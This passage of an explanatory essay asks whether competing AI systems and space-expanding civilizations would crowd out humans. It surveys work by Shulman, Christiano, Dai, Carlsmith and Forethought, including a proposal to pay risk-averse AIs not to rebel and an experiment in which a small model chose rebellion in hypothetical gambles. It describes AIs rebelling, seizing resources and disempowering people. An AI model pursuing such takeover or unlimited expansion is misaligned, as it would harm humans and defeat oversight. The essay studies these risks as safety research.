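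Easier cooperation could also speed up expansion. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer new land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge thinks such problems have kept empires from growing indefinitely, and that groups of AIs that don't face these problems could merge into enormous "super-minds". He accepts that this might end in a singleton.

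Several people who commented on the talk doubted that any of this would protect humans. One compared AI societies to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements, and said that a world of only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from being friendly only while it is useful. A reply, apparently by Millidge, conceded that the cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans". He claims only that competition can produce goodness, and that in human evolution it sometimes did.

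His suggestions for including humans are tentative. Developers could give values that overlap with human ones to as many AIs as possible, so that a large coalition would have reason to stop any AI that threatened people. Better connections between brains and computers might let humans take part more directly. Without such measures, selection could favour groups of AIs that cooperate and expand together at everyone else's expense.

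### How industry could crowd people out

The bidding that could take land away from people could also make electricity too expensive for them. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,500 at 15 cents each. If a data centre can earn a dollar from every kilowatt-hour, it may be willing to pay nearly that much, and the household's bill could approach $10,000. High prices would encourage companies to build more power stations, which would lower the bill as long as there was room to build them. If AI did most jobs more cheaply than people, many households would also have less income to pay with.

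*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that political remedies could weaken at the same time, even if no AI seizes power. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as a state with large oil revenues can depend less on taxpayers. Citizens could vote to restrict the companies, but the companies would have more money to spend on politics.

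This argument assumes that legal rights lose force once the people who hold them are no longer useful, which isn't certain. Retired people in rich democracies don't work, yet they keep their property and have a lot of political influence. But they live among workers who expect to retire, and under courts and police forces run by humans. An economy run by AIs might lack both protections.

Physical limits make the problem more serious. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or roughly 174,000 terawatts. Humans currently use about 20 terawatts. Thirteen doublings would bring that close to all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and another 31 would bring it close to the Sun's entire output. The table gives approximate figures for some intermediate points.

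| Doublings of present energy use | Power in terawatts | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Present human use |
| 7 | 2,600 | Waste heat would warm Earth more than a doubling of carbon dioxide |
| 8 | 5,000 | Output of solar panels covering nearly all land, at 20% efficiency |
| 13 | 160,000 | Nearly all the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 44 | 350 trillion | Nearly the Sun's whole output |

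The waste heat row assumes that the energy comes from nuclear power or collectors in space, because panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. The panel row leaves no land for farms or towns. People would be in danger well before either point was reached.

Thirteen doublings of energy use would take around 450 years if it grew by about 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, and 13 years if it doubled every year. In the example of the thrifty firms, capital doubles about seven times before those firms hold half of it. If energy use grew at the same rate as capital, Earth would be dangerously hot or covered in panels at about the time those firms reached half.

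Almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, so an expanding industry would eventually do most of its growing in space. Cheap rockets could let it move there before its early doublings had used up Earth's resources. Whether its owners would then leave the planet alone depends on their goals.

### What companies are building now

The largest technology companies are expanding fast. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon Capex Spending to Hit $725 Billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77%, from about $410 billion in 2025. Two of them have since raised their plans. Amazon's rose to about $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy Said Amazon Will Spend $220 Billion This Year* (Fortune, 2026), and that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose to $195–205 billion, according to *Alphabet's Stock Sinks After It Bumps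 Up AI Infrastructure Spending Yet Again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Much of the money goes into chips and data centres, but the totals also include other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Some companies also want to put computers in orbit, where solar panels can work almost without interruption. *Exploring a Space-Based, Scalable AI Infrastructure System Design* (Google, 2025) described a plan for solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, and Google aimed to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Both are still proposals, and the satellites would depend on chips and rockets made on Earth.

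This is a race between companies that humans run. Executives decide how much to spend, and investors can make them stop. Companies can also slow down for other reasons, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. A company may spend heavily one year because its managers expect high demand and cut back the next because they were wrong, so the differences between companies don't last in the way selection requires. Assadi also wouldn't count business competition as an evolutionary future if a society deliberately set it up to serve some purpose.

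The AI systems themselves gain nothing that they can pass on. When a company replaces one model with another, the company keeps the chips, and the old model has no savings to rent its own. Competition would begin to select among AI systems if they controlled their own earnings and spent them on more copies of themselves or on building successors that did the same.

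## The view that patient actors can keep up with pure expanders

An AI system that controlled its own earnings could be patient, expanding first and pursuing its other goals later. If it wanted to build a billion comfortable homes, it might start by buying power stations, and it would look exactly like a pure expander until it stopped buying them. If patient actors can do this, selection for fast growth doesn't have to favour actors that want only to grow.

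The researcher Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to Hanson's race in a September 2012 blog post. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists the post as *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, a title that roughly summarizes its argument.

### Expand first, use the resources later

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into huge numbers of happy lives, while the other civilization wants only to expand as fast as possible. If the pure expanders took nearly everything, the Eudaimonians would lose almost all of what they hoped for, but an even split with no waste could be half as good for them as having the whole universe.

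Shulman expects something close to the even split, because the Eudaimonians can postpone the happy lives. They expand at nearly top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start using what they hold. Hanson's colonies fell behind if they kept back resources for art or comfort, but a patient colony keeps back only the room it needs to store instructions for later.

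These instructions would be tiny compared with everything else on board. A self-reproducing probe needs an AI to run it, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might add a billionth to this. The data store might be a small part of the probe compared with the engines, shielding and factory equipment, so the loss of speed could be as little as one part in a trillion. In that case, by the time the pure expanders had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind and arrive less than four days late. The instructions could be shorter still if the probe only had to obey orders sent after it.

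In the earlier illustration of Hanson's model, a line of colonists that kept back 1% of its resources fell a whole flight behind after about 630 flights. A line that kept back a trillionth would take about 6 trillion flights to fall that far behind. At 30 light-years each, those flights would cover 190 trillion light-years.

Space is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can only reach galaxies within some billions of light-years. Shulman accepts that in an endless universe full of unclaimed resources, even the smallest handicap would eventually be ruinous, because the faster civilization would surround the slower one and take everything beyond. In our universe, the limit on how far probes can travel also limits how far the slower civilization can fall behind.

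### How small the handicap has to be

Shulman's conclusion depends heavily on his guess of one part in a trillion. Suppose the two civilizations start ten light-years apart, as in his example, and each spreads at a constant speed near that of light and keeps whatever it reaches first. The slower one then gets everything inside a sphere whose width is the starting distance divided by the handicap. With a handicap of a trillionth, the sphere is ten trillion light-years wide, so the part of its edge within reach is almost a flat plane halfway between the two civilizations. With larger handicaps, the sphere is smaller and the faster civilization closes in behind the slower one. The table shows how they would divide a region with a radius of 10 billion light-years, ignoring accidents and the expansion of space.

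| Loss of speed | Slower civilization's share |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.96% |
| One part in 10 billion | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% |
| One part in 100 million | 0.01% |

The Eudaimonians would still do well if Shulman's estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, but they would get almost nothing if it were wrong by a factor of ten thousand. However, he also points out that collisions, supernovae and awkward gaps between stars would delay real colonization by far more than four days, so luck would decide who reached most galaxies first. A handicap would have to be large compared with these random delays before the slower side lost much.

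A late start could matter more than a slow probe. In the same simple model, a civilization that leaves a year after its neighbour but travels as fast gets 45% instead of 50%. If it leaves more than ten years late, it gets nothing beyond its home, because its neighbour has already arrived. AI systems that began side by side on Earth would be a fraction of a light-second apart, so even a short delay could be a serious disadvantage unless luck made up for it. Shulman's argument covers what a civilization loses by carrying a purpose across the universe, but not what it loses by delaying its departure to choose one.

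### When to stop burning

A patient expander would burn resources for speed too. Shulman mentions taking apart whole solar systems to build multistage rockets, for a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would do this early if it worked, since a small gain in speed might win them many more galaxies than they used up.

The gains shrink as the reachable universe fills up, because each new colony has fewer places left to send its own seeds. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases, and could cut back well before reaching them. Pure expanders would carry on, and might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes so they could send the frontier advice that briefly made it a trillionth faster.

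Hanson largely agreed when he commented on the post. He wrote that an actor that starts with a large part of the frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources. To do so, it must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each oasis until it is too far behind to affect the race. Hanson added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

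This seems a good answer to the problem of self-control. A program can follow the rule "do nothing but expand until you are a million light-years behind the edge" for as long as its copies stay accurate, and Shulman thinks error-correcting codes would make serious mutations extremely rare. Hanson's 1998 model allows such rules, because it lets colonists change their behaviour according to where they are in the wave. Foresight is harder, because a colony can lose ground it could have won if it stops expanding too early, or burn resources it could have enjoyed if it stops too late.

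Their agreement also concerns only how the survivors divide what is left. If the race used up 90% of all resources, a patient expander that exactly matched its rival would end up with 5% of the original total.

Another reader asked who would fund probes that make strangers happy in a billion years, when plain replicators would be easier to build. Shulman answered that the first launches would need an enormous effort, and that endless copying is not an exciting cause. Probes with another purpose could offer their backers benefits such as scientific information, protection from rivals, or even matter shipped slowly home from elsewhere in the galaxy.

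The same reader worried that owners might have to spend everything on defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would protect them. Attackers might still spoil very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that the same energy would run more computation. In that case, owners could use their resources quickly and accept a smaller benefit.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

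In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) turned the idea into a general claim about people and AI. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with other goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that wins them about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want. If this is true, people who start with most of the world's resources can expect to keep most of them. Suppose a hundred groups each hold 1% of everything and one of them is a pure paperclip maker. If the other 99 can copy whatever it does, there is no reason for any of them to end up with less than it does.

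The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then put a mark anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. In both the game and Christiano's version, "stealing" a strategy means copying it, so the rival still has it.

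The proof works because both players face the same game and can make the same moves. Christiano doesn't claim that this is always true of people and AI systems. He wrote down the assumption to use as a premise in other arguments, and much of the post is about how it could fail. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that the assumption makes more sense as something researchers should try to make true.

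Dai's main objection there was that people make mistakes. An AI that does what its owner wants may inherit the owner's impatience and confusion, and lose to one that has no such owner. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to give detailed orders, such as to start a car company, and can just ask the AI to make money and make sure the owner stays in control of it. He thought that if many people cared little about the far future, AI systems that cared more would gain a one-time advantage, but the competition would otherwise work the same way. Dai pointed out that people could still lose much of the universe to a one-time advantage. Christiano shared a related worry, that people might give their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

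Dai later described a small game in which copying fails even though both players are perfectly rational. The players, A and B, can't both win. A values its own win at 3 and B's win at 2, while B values its own win at 3 and A's win at 0. If both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice with its own button. If both pass, a coin toss decides the winner.

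B would press, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. If A passes, it can therefore expect 60% of 2, or 1.2. Pressing gives A 1.8 and surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders and B wins everything without pressing the button. A can't copy B's strategy, because B's willingness to risk ruin comes from not caring what happens if it loses.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that this matters less than it seems for people who care mostly about the far future. He thought that if they could reliably make AI systems pursue the goals they gave them, competition for long-run resources would be nearly constant-sum, meaning that one side's loss would be another's gain. Strategy-stealing works best in such games. Dai disagreed because nobody gains what one side burns in Hanson's commons, and he illustrated the point with a contest between two players.

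### A contest for the next galaxy

In a contest model, each player's share of a prize depends on how much it spends relative to the others. Dai's players each own half of galaxy 1 and compete for galaxy 2, which is the same size. A spends an amount cA of what it owns and B spends cB, and each gets a share of galaxy 2 equal to its share of the total spending. The spending itself is lost. A ends up with

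0.5 − cA + cA/(cA + cB)

A's share of galaxy 2 grows at a rate of cB/(cA + cB)² per extra unit it spends. A should stop when that rate falls to 1, which happens when (cA + cB)² = cB. B faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount c. Then 4c² = c, so c = 0.25. Each player uses up half of what it had, gets half of galaxy 2, and ends up with 0.75. If they had split galaxy 2 evenly without a race, each would have had 1.

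Neither can safely stop alone. If B spent nothing while A spent 0.25, A would end up with 1.25 and B with 0.5.

Now suppose B is a pure expander and spends its whole half of galaxy 1. A's best reply is to spend √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.21. B then wins 71% of galaxy 2 and A wins 29%. Including what it saved from galaxy 1, A ends up with 0.59, while B has 0.71. A could have tied B by spending its whole half too, but it would have ended up with only 0.5.

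So the patient actor doesn't keep up in this case. This result depends on the two galaxies being about the same size. Dai's comment covers only that case, but the same formula gives the results for other sizes. The table uses galaxy 1 as the unit and assumes that A always chooses its best reply.

| Size of galaxy 2 | A spends | A ends up with | Pure expander ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
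| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

When the prize is at least twice the size of what the players already hold, A does best by spending everything, so it behaves exactly like the pure expander. This is the case in Shulman's early race, where one star system may lead to billions. When the prize is less than half of what the players hold, as in Shulman's late race with few oases left, A ends up richer because the expander spends more than it wins. The pure expander comes out ahead only when the prize is between these two sizes, and Dai's example is close to the case where its lead is greatest.

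The middle could last a long time if equally large galaxies kept appearing. If A planned only one galaxy ahead, the expander would win 71% of galaxy 2, 84% of galaxy 3 and 92% of galaxy 4, and its share of each new galaxy would keep rising towards 100%. Yet it would never own more than one galaxy at a time, because it would have burned the others, while A would still have about 0.62 of a galaxy from the early rounds. This assumes that A could defend its savings using few resources. The whole model also assumes that a player that doubles its spending doubles its odds against its rival, which may not be true of spacecraft that already fly at nearly the speed of light.

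### Regrettable waste and real disadvantage

The model quantifies Carlsmith's distinction between a race that both sides regret and one that a pure expander welcomes. Two players who both want to use the galaxies get 0.75 each instead of a possible 1, so both would gain from an enforceable treaty. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* similarly argues that a free-for-all could reward racing even if every star system were easy to defend, though it calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear".

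Wanting to use resources for something other than expansion can be a disadvantage against a pure expander. Carlsmith's example is an expander that reaches a new galaxy and burns it all to get to the next one 1% faster. Somebody who wanted to turn that galaxy into happy lives, or even into paperclips, would find this absurd, and might therefore lose to the pure expander. If defence required a lot of resources, there could also be an arms race. Carlsmith imagines pure expanders enjoying that as well, and compares offering them a deal to cooperating with a leopard.

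Whether a deal is possible depends on what the expander values. In Dai's contest the expander ends up with 0.71, and a treaty would give it 1. If it wanted the largest possible territory, it should sign. It would refuse only if it valued speed or the spending itself. Carlsmith accepts that this is an odd case and that it is slightly unfair of him to choose the rival from every possible set of values. The process that produces real competitors might never produce one with those values.

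He lists other ways in which strategy-stealing could fail, most of which need no such rival.

- An actor may refuse on principle to lie, cheat or steal, and compete with others who don't mind.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An actor that cares about these things would be doing harm by copying it. Carlsmith doubts that a century of success for liberal societies tells us much about which political systems compete best in the long run.
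- An actor may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
- Some actors may not care whether their successors share their values, and so save the cost of making sure.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Reckless actors may move first. They may even be making mistakes by their own standards, but they save the time that others spend thinking.

The third of these matters most to people on Earth. Carlsmith compares AI systems to a security guard whom parents hire to protect their children. The guard acts on the parents' values, and the children benefit without having to fight anyone. Similarly, humans who could no longer compete as workers might still do well if capable AI systems worked for them. But an AI that must keep farmland, clean air and sunlight available for its owners can't copy a rival that covers the same land with solar panels. Patient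 expanders would also be dangerous if they put off using their resources for anything good until the race was over, because the people living on those resources couldn't wait that long.

The last item is a problem for anyone who wants to decide carefully how to use the resources. For this reason, one commenter on Carlsmith's talk called a race to launch the first probes a serious failure of strategy-stealing. The same commenter also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could trigger it, patient growth would not protect everyone else.

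How much pure expanders could take depends largely on defence. One commenter gave about an 80% chance that resources in space are much easier to hold than to take, and estimated that doing nothing about pure expanders would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. The commenter's main doubt was that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that defence will win in space, and he finds their confidence surprising.

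### How bleak a world of pure expanders would be

Carlsmith isn't certain that losing to pure expanders would be as bad as it sounds. To keep winning, they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become as intelligent as they could, so they wouldn't be mindless, and learning and discovery would continue. If every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. He considers it an open question whether all such minds are conscious, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to say.

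Carlsmith has less hope for other things people value. Pure expanders might feel pleasure when they get what they want, but he finds this harder to believe. Some people think that things that work well look beautiful, as a gazelle does, but he replies that missiles aren't very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to be kind to the weak.

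A world of pure expanders might at least be varied. People who dislike the idea of a universe full of paperclips often object to the repetition, and continuing competition could produce something more like an ecosystem, in which strategies keep changing. Carlsmith suggests that how we feel about such a future may depend on how we feel about wild nature today, with its mixture of good and bad. He still thinks we shouldn't simply let unlimited competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

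## The view that satiable goals would end the race

The civilizations in Shulman's race and the players in Dai's contest all want as much as they can get, but many goals can be met with limited resources. An AI system whose only purpose is to supply one town with clean water needs pipes, pumps and reservoirs, and has no use for the resources of a galaxy. If most AI systems had goals like this, they might stop expanding long before they had any reason to burn resources or attack one another.

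### Enough for everyone

Space holds far more resources than modest goals require. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate that spacecraft from Earth could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, if nobody else has taken them. Divided equally, even the lower figure comes to about 125 million stars for each of eight billion people, or a trillion for each of a million AI systems.

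Many wants have diminishing returns, so a rich society can almost fully satisfy them with a small part of its income. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of output pays everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. The world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They also point out that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none.

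An actor with modest wants has little to gain from a war. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) proposed that whether an AI attacks depends mainly on how well it expects to do by cooperating compared with fighting. Suppose an AI wants only to run a library that one star can power. A neighbour offers it one star for certain, while a war would give it a 90% chance of a million stars and a 10% chance of nothing. It should take the offer, because it has no use for the extra stars and a war would carry a 10% chance of leaving it without its library.

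When AIs want different amounts, they can strike such bargains while giving up little. If the library's AI reached a thousand stars first, it could give 999 of them to a neighbour that wants as many as possible, in return for help guarding the last one. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats trade and compromise among people with different values as the most likely route to a near-best future, though only under the right conditions.

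However, some values have no natural limit. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* says that there is "plenty to go around" in space. *Superintelligence 25*, a commentary on the book, replies that this is true on some views of what matters and false on others. If every additional happy life makes the world better, all spare resources should go into creating more people. The desire for status can also be limitless, since somebody who wants to be the richest person in town will need more for as long as the neighbours keep getting richer.

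An AI could also have many goals at once, and one goal without a limit is enough to keep it expanding. If its goals are a tidy laboratory, a complete collection of chess games and as many digits of pi as possible, it will soon achieve the first two, but it can always compute more digits of pi.

### Having enough and having almost enough

Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how much an actor prefers one outcome to another. For the AI with the water supply, utility stops rising once the town has its water. Another actor's utility might keep rising towards a ceiling without ever reaching it. For example, the utility of an actor with w galaxies might be 1 − e^(−10w). Half a galaxy would then bring it to 99.3% of the ceiling, and a whole galaxy to 99.995%.

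The two actors would behave very differently in Dai's contest, though both seem easy to please. Players with the utility just described would race as before, each burning a quarter of a galaxy and ending up with 0.75 of a galaxy, up from 0.5. The extra quarter raises their satisfaction only from 99.3% to 99.94%, but they have no better use for the resources. As long as an actor knows what each choice will bring, a very weak preference for more leads to the same choices as a very strong one.

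Uncertainty can remove A's reason to race. Suppose that each player's share of the spending is instead its chance of winning all of galaxy 2. If B spends a quarter of a galaxy, A does best by spending nothing, because losing part of the half it already has would hurt far more than a second galaxy would help. But A might be able to avoid most of the risk by sending many small probes to different stars, so that good and bad luck largely cancelled out, and it would then have a reason to race again.

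Even a goal with a fixed limit may not stop an AI from expanding. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarizes part of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that wants to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still use more resources to check. If it starts 99% sure and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, six checks reduce its doubt to one in 100 million, which is still not zero. An AI with nothing else to do might keep building better instruments forever.

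Bostrom has made a similar argument about safety. An AI whose goals concerned only its home planet might still harvest other stars to power computers that plan the best use of the planet and to build stronger defences around it. This would take very few of the AI's existing resources, because it would need only one successful self-reproducing probe, whose descendants would do the rest. Even a tiny benefit could therefore justify the expansion.

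These arguments apply most clearly to an AI without serious rivals. Bostrom says competition complicates them in ways nobody fully understands, and a late starter might find that others had already claimed every star. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept the worry that AI systems with harmless goals could do harm by gathering resources, but they describe the earlier arguments for it as mainly philosophical.

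A small dislike of using resources would stop the endless checking. Suppose the paperclip maker dislikes each check one millionth as much as failing to make the ten paperclips. It would run four checks and stop, because the fifth would reduce its doubt by slightly less than a millionth. The same dislike could limit how many stars it harvested for security, unless it faced a real threat. So satiable goals would end the race only if the actors also had some reason to stop once they had enough.

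### Training AI systems to prefer modest, safe gains

Developers might be able to make AI systems easier to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to value each additional amount of money or computing power less than the last. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have goals its developers never intended, they could pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a good chance of a small payment to a lower chance of conquering the universe.

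The proposal recommends the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly the value of money runs out. Suppose α is 0.01 for wealth in dollars, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. The payment x has to satisfy

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This requires about $394. If the AI had 90% confidence in the promise, $82 would be enough. Forethought calculates that $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

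But no payment would be enough if the AI thought that a rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to pay. The utility of any payment is less than 1, so even if humans offered the whole universe, a 51% chance of receiving it would be worth less than a 52% chance of taking it. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with extremely powerful AI systems that were nearly certain of winning. It hopes that earlier systems, less sure of success, would reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

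Making an AI more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. An AI that cared about the total number of paperclips in the world might see conquest as a way to protect itself from unpredictable events, though Forethought calculates that slightly higher payments would outweigh that motive. One critic imagined an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. If it suspected that aliens who love red paperclips might exist somewhere in space, it would want a lot of resources for a future war.

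Nobody knows whether the training would work when it mattered, because developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. In early experiments, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles for prizes of up to $100 and then asked it about gambles for astronomical prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. The best methods raised this to about 70%, so it still chose to rebel in almost a third of cases. That is a large change from such small prizes, but answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a powerful AI would do if the stakes were real.

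On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any chosen preferences. Anyone who could make such an AI risk-averse about paperclips could presumably also make it not want to cover the universe with them. In the same discussion, one of the proposal's authors was unsure whether the training would be reliable for superintelligent systems, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying, and somewhat better for less capable systems.

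The proposal is meant to prevent rebellion and might do little to slow a peaceful expansion. A risk-averse AI would still buy another power station if it could be sure of a profit. It would turn down risky investments, but that could put it at a disadvantage. Suppose an AI with the recommended utility function and an α of 0.01 can repeatedly make a bet with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. It would stake about $20 each time, whether it owned a thousand dollars or a billion, and gain about $4 per bet on average. A rival that always staked a fifth of its wealth would typically see that wealth grow by 2% per bet. If both ran their own businesses, selection would strongly favour the rival.

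### When only one player has had enough

Dai's contest also shows the difference between every actor having enough and only some having enough. If half a galaxy fully satisfies each player, neither spends anything, galaxy 2 stays empty, and each ends up with the 0.5 it wants.

If only A is satisfied with what it has, A still puts no resources into the race, and B can take all of galaxy 2 using almost none. B then owns 1.5 galaxies, twice as much as it would have had after racing a rival like itself. A still has 0.5, which is now 25% of the total. Once B has taken nine galaxies in this way, A's share is 5%, and B owns 19 times as much as A.

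Satiable goals could end the waste of racing without stopping the fastest expanders from taking nearly everything. They would even make expansion easier for those systems. If system A is satisfied with half a galaxy and system B wants as much as it can get, B doesn't have to outrun A and can save the resources it would have used in a race. A's share of the total would shrink, but that wouldn't harm A as long as B can't take A's half galaxy or doesn't try.

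The same kind of calculation gives a rough estimate of how much A would need to spend on defence. Suppose B is considering an attack, and each unit A spends on defence counts as much as k units of attack. The share B captures of what A has left is B's spending divided by the sum of B's spending and k times A's. B can then gain more than it spends only if k times A's spending is less than what A has left. A can make every attack unprofitable by spending 1/(k + 1) of its holding on defence, which is half if defence has no advantage and a tenth if k is 9.

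The resources this takes don't depend on how rich B is, because B won't spend more on a conquest than it expects to gain. This limit no longer protects A if B enjoys fighting or is willing to lose ten stars to capture one. The table compares the two cases, with A holding 0.5 galaxies and B holding 9.5.

| Value of k | Galaxies A must spend to make every attack unprofitable | Galaxies A must spend to keep nine tenths of the rest if B spends everything |
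|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 85.5 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| 999 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |

A moderate defence advantage secures A's holding against a rival that wants a profit, but if the rival is willing to spend everything, A needs either an enormous advantage or to have grown much richer before the attack. A satiable actor that feared such a rival would have good reason to join the race, even if it wanted only its half galaxy. The calculation also covers only one attack, and a holder that had to rebuild its defences every century would use up resources each time.

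### How easy it would be to hold a star

Hanson assumed that holding an oasis takes far fewer resources than seizing one. One reason is the energy needed for travel. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, about the energy of a three-megaton bomb. An invader that wants to use the star must also slow down on arrival, usually with fuel it has carried the whole way. The defender already has a star's worth of energy and material on the spot.

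Scorched-earth tactics could add to the defender's advantage. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of capturing a star system, but the defender can destroy 90% of its usable resources before losing it. The attacker's expected gain is then only 6% of the original resources. If defeat is certain, the defender loses nothing more by destroying them. But a defender with a town or a library to protect might prefer to surrender, and an attacker who knew this would be less deterred.

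These arguments are stronger against theft than against destruction. If nobody slows it down, the kilogram that took so much energy to accelerate hits with the energy of a three-megaton bomb. It might also arrive with little warning. If an attacker ten light-years away launches a weapon at 99% of the speed of light, the light from the launch arrives only about 37 days before the weapon does. Destroying a neighbour yields no resources, but that might not deter a pure expander that wanted to remove a possible rival.

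The commenter who gave the 80% estimate under Carlsmith's talk reasoned that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever gets to a resource first can therefore use a small fraction of it for defence, and an attacker would have to send far more. The commenter also worried that destructive chain reactions might make stars much harder to hold, if somebody could make a star explode or efficiently collapse it into a black hole.

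Others asked for more support, and one thought it contradictory to believe in both a defence advantage and vacuum decay. The commenter replied that "defence" here means keeping resources from people who want to use them, and that vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. The commenter put the chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at around 40%, based on reports from well-informed people. Another participant suggested that an actor in a hurry might benefit from vacuum decay, since patient rivals would stop fighting over a region about to disappear. The commenter agreed that this was possible in principle.

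Carlsmith's surprise at such confidence seems reasonable, since nobody has yet fought a war in space. On Earth, the advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders as technology has changed. Castle walls protected their owners well until attackers had good cannon. Carlsmith also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, because a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Probes built for speed might be bad at attacking defended territory, so the first to reach the empty galaxies wouldn't necessarily be the best at taking occupied ones. But an expander that already owned nineteen times as much as its neighbour would have enough resources to build probes for both purposes.

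### Whether anyone would leave Earth its sunlight

Humans who no longer ran the economy would be like player A with almost nothing to spend on defence. A satiable AI wouldn't necessarily be safe for them either. If it wanted only one planet's worth of computers, it might use Earth because Earth is nearest. If it wanted less, or had already moved most of its industry into space, humans would still need it to leave a small gap in its solar collectors for Earth's sunlight.

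Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that nobody gives something away just because it is a tiny part of what they own. An expander would need a reason to give up the sunlight, and people have suggested trade, slight kindness or property rights as possible reasons.

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the worse producer can concentrate on whatever it is least bad at. But this guarantees only that people could earn something, which might not be enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but few people thought the work was worth the cost of feeding them. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would supply about 80 kilowatts on average, assuming sunlight of 200 watts per square metre and 20% efficiency. If computers running on 80 kilowatts could do more valuable work than one person, the land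 would earn more under panels than under wheat.

People might do better to trade early, while AI systems still needed human factories, permits and goodwill. They could ask for a permanent guarantee of Earth's land and sunlight. A civilization that expected to have a trillion stars would give up very little by agreeing. In the bargain that Forethought proposes, humans have to convince AI systems that they will pay. A permanent guarantee would be difficult to maintain because AI systems would have to keep their word long after humans had lost any way to punish them for breaking it.

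The argument from kindness requires only a little kindness. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about people's enjoyment of cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the economy grows, protecting animals requires less and less sacrifice, until even the slightest concern for them is enough to end the practice. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued human survival at more than about half a billionth of everything it could get from the Sun would leave Earth its sunlight.

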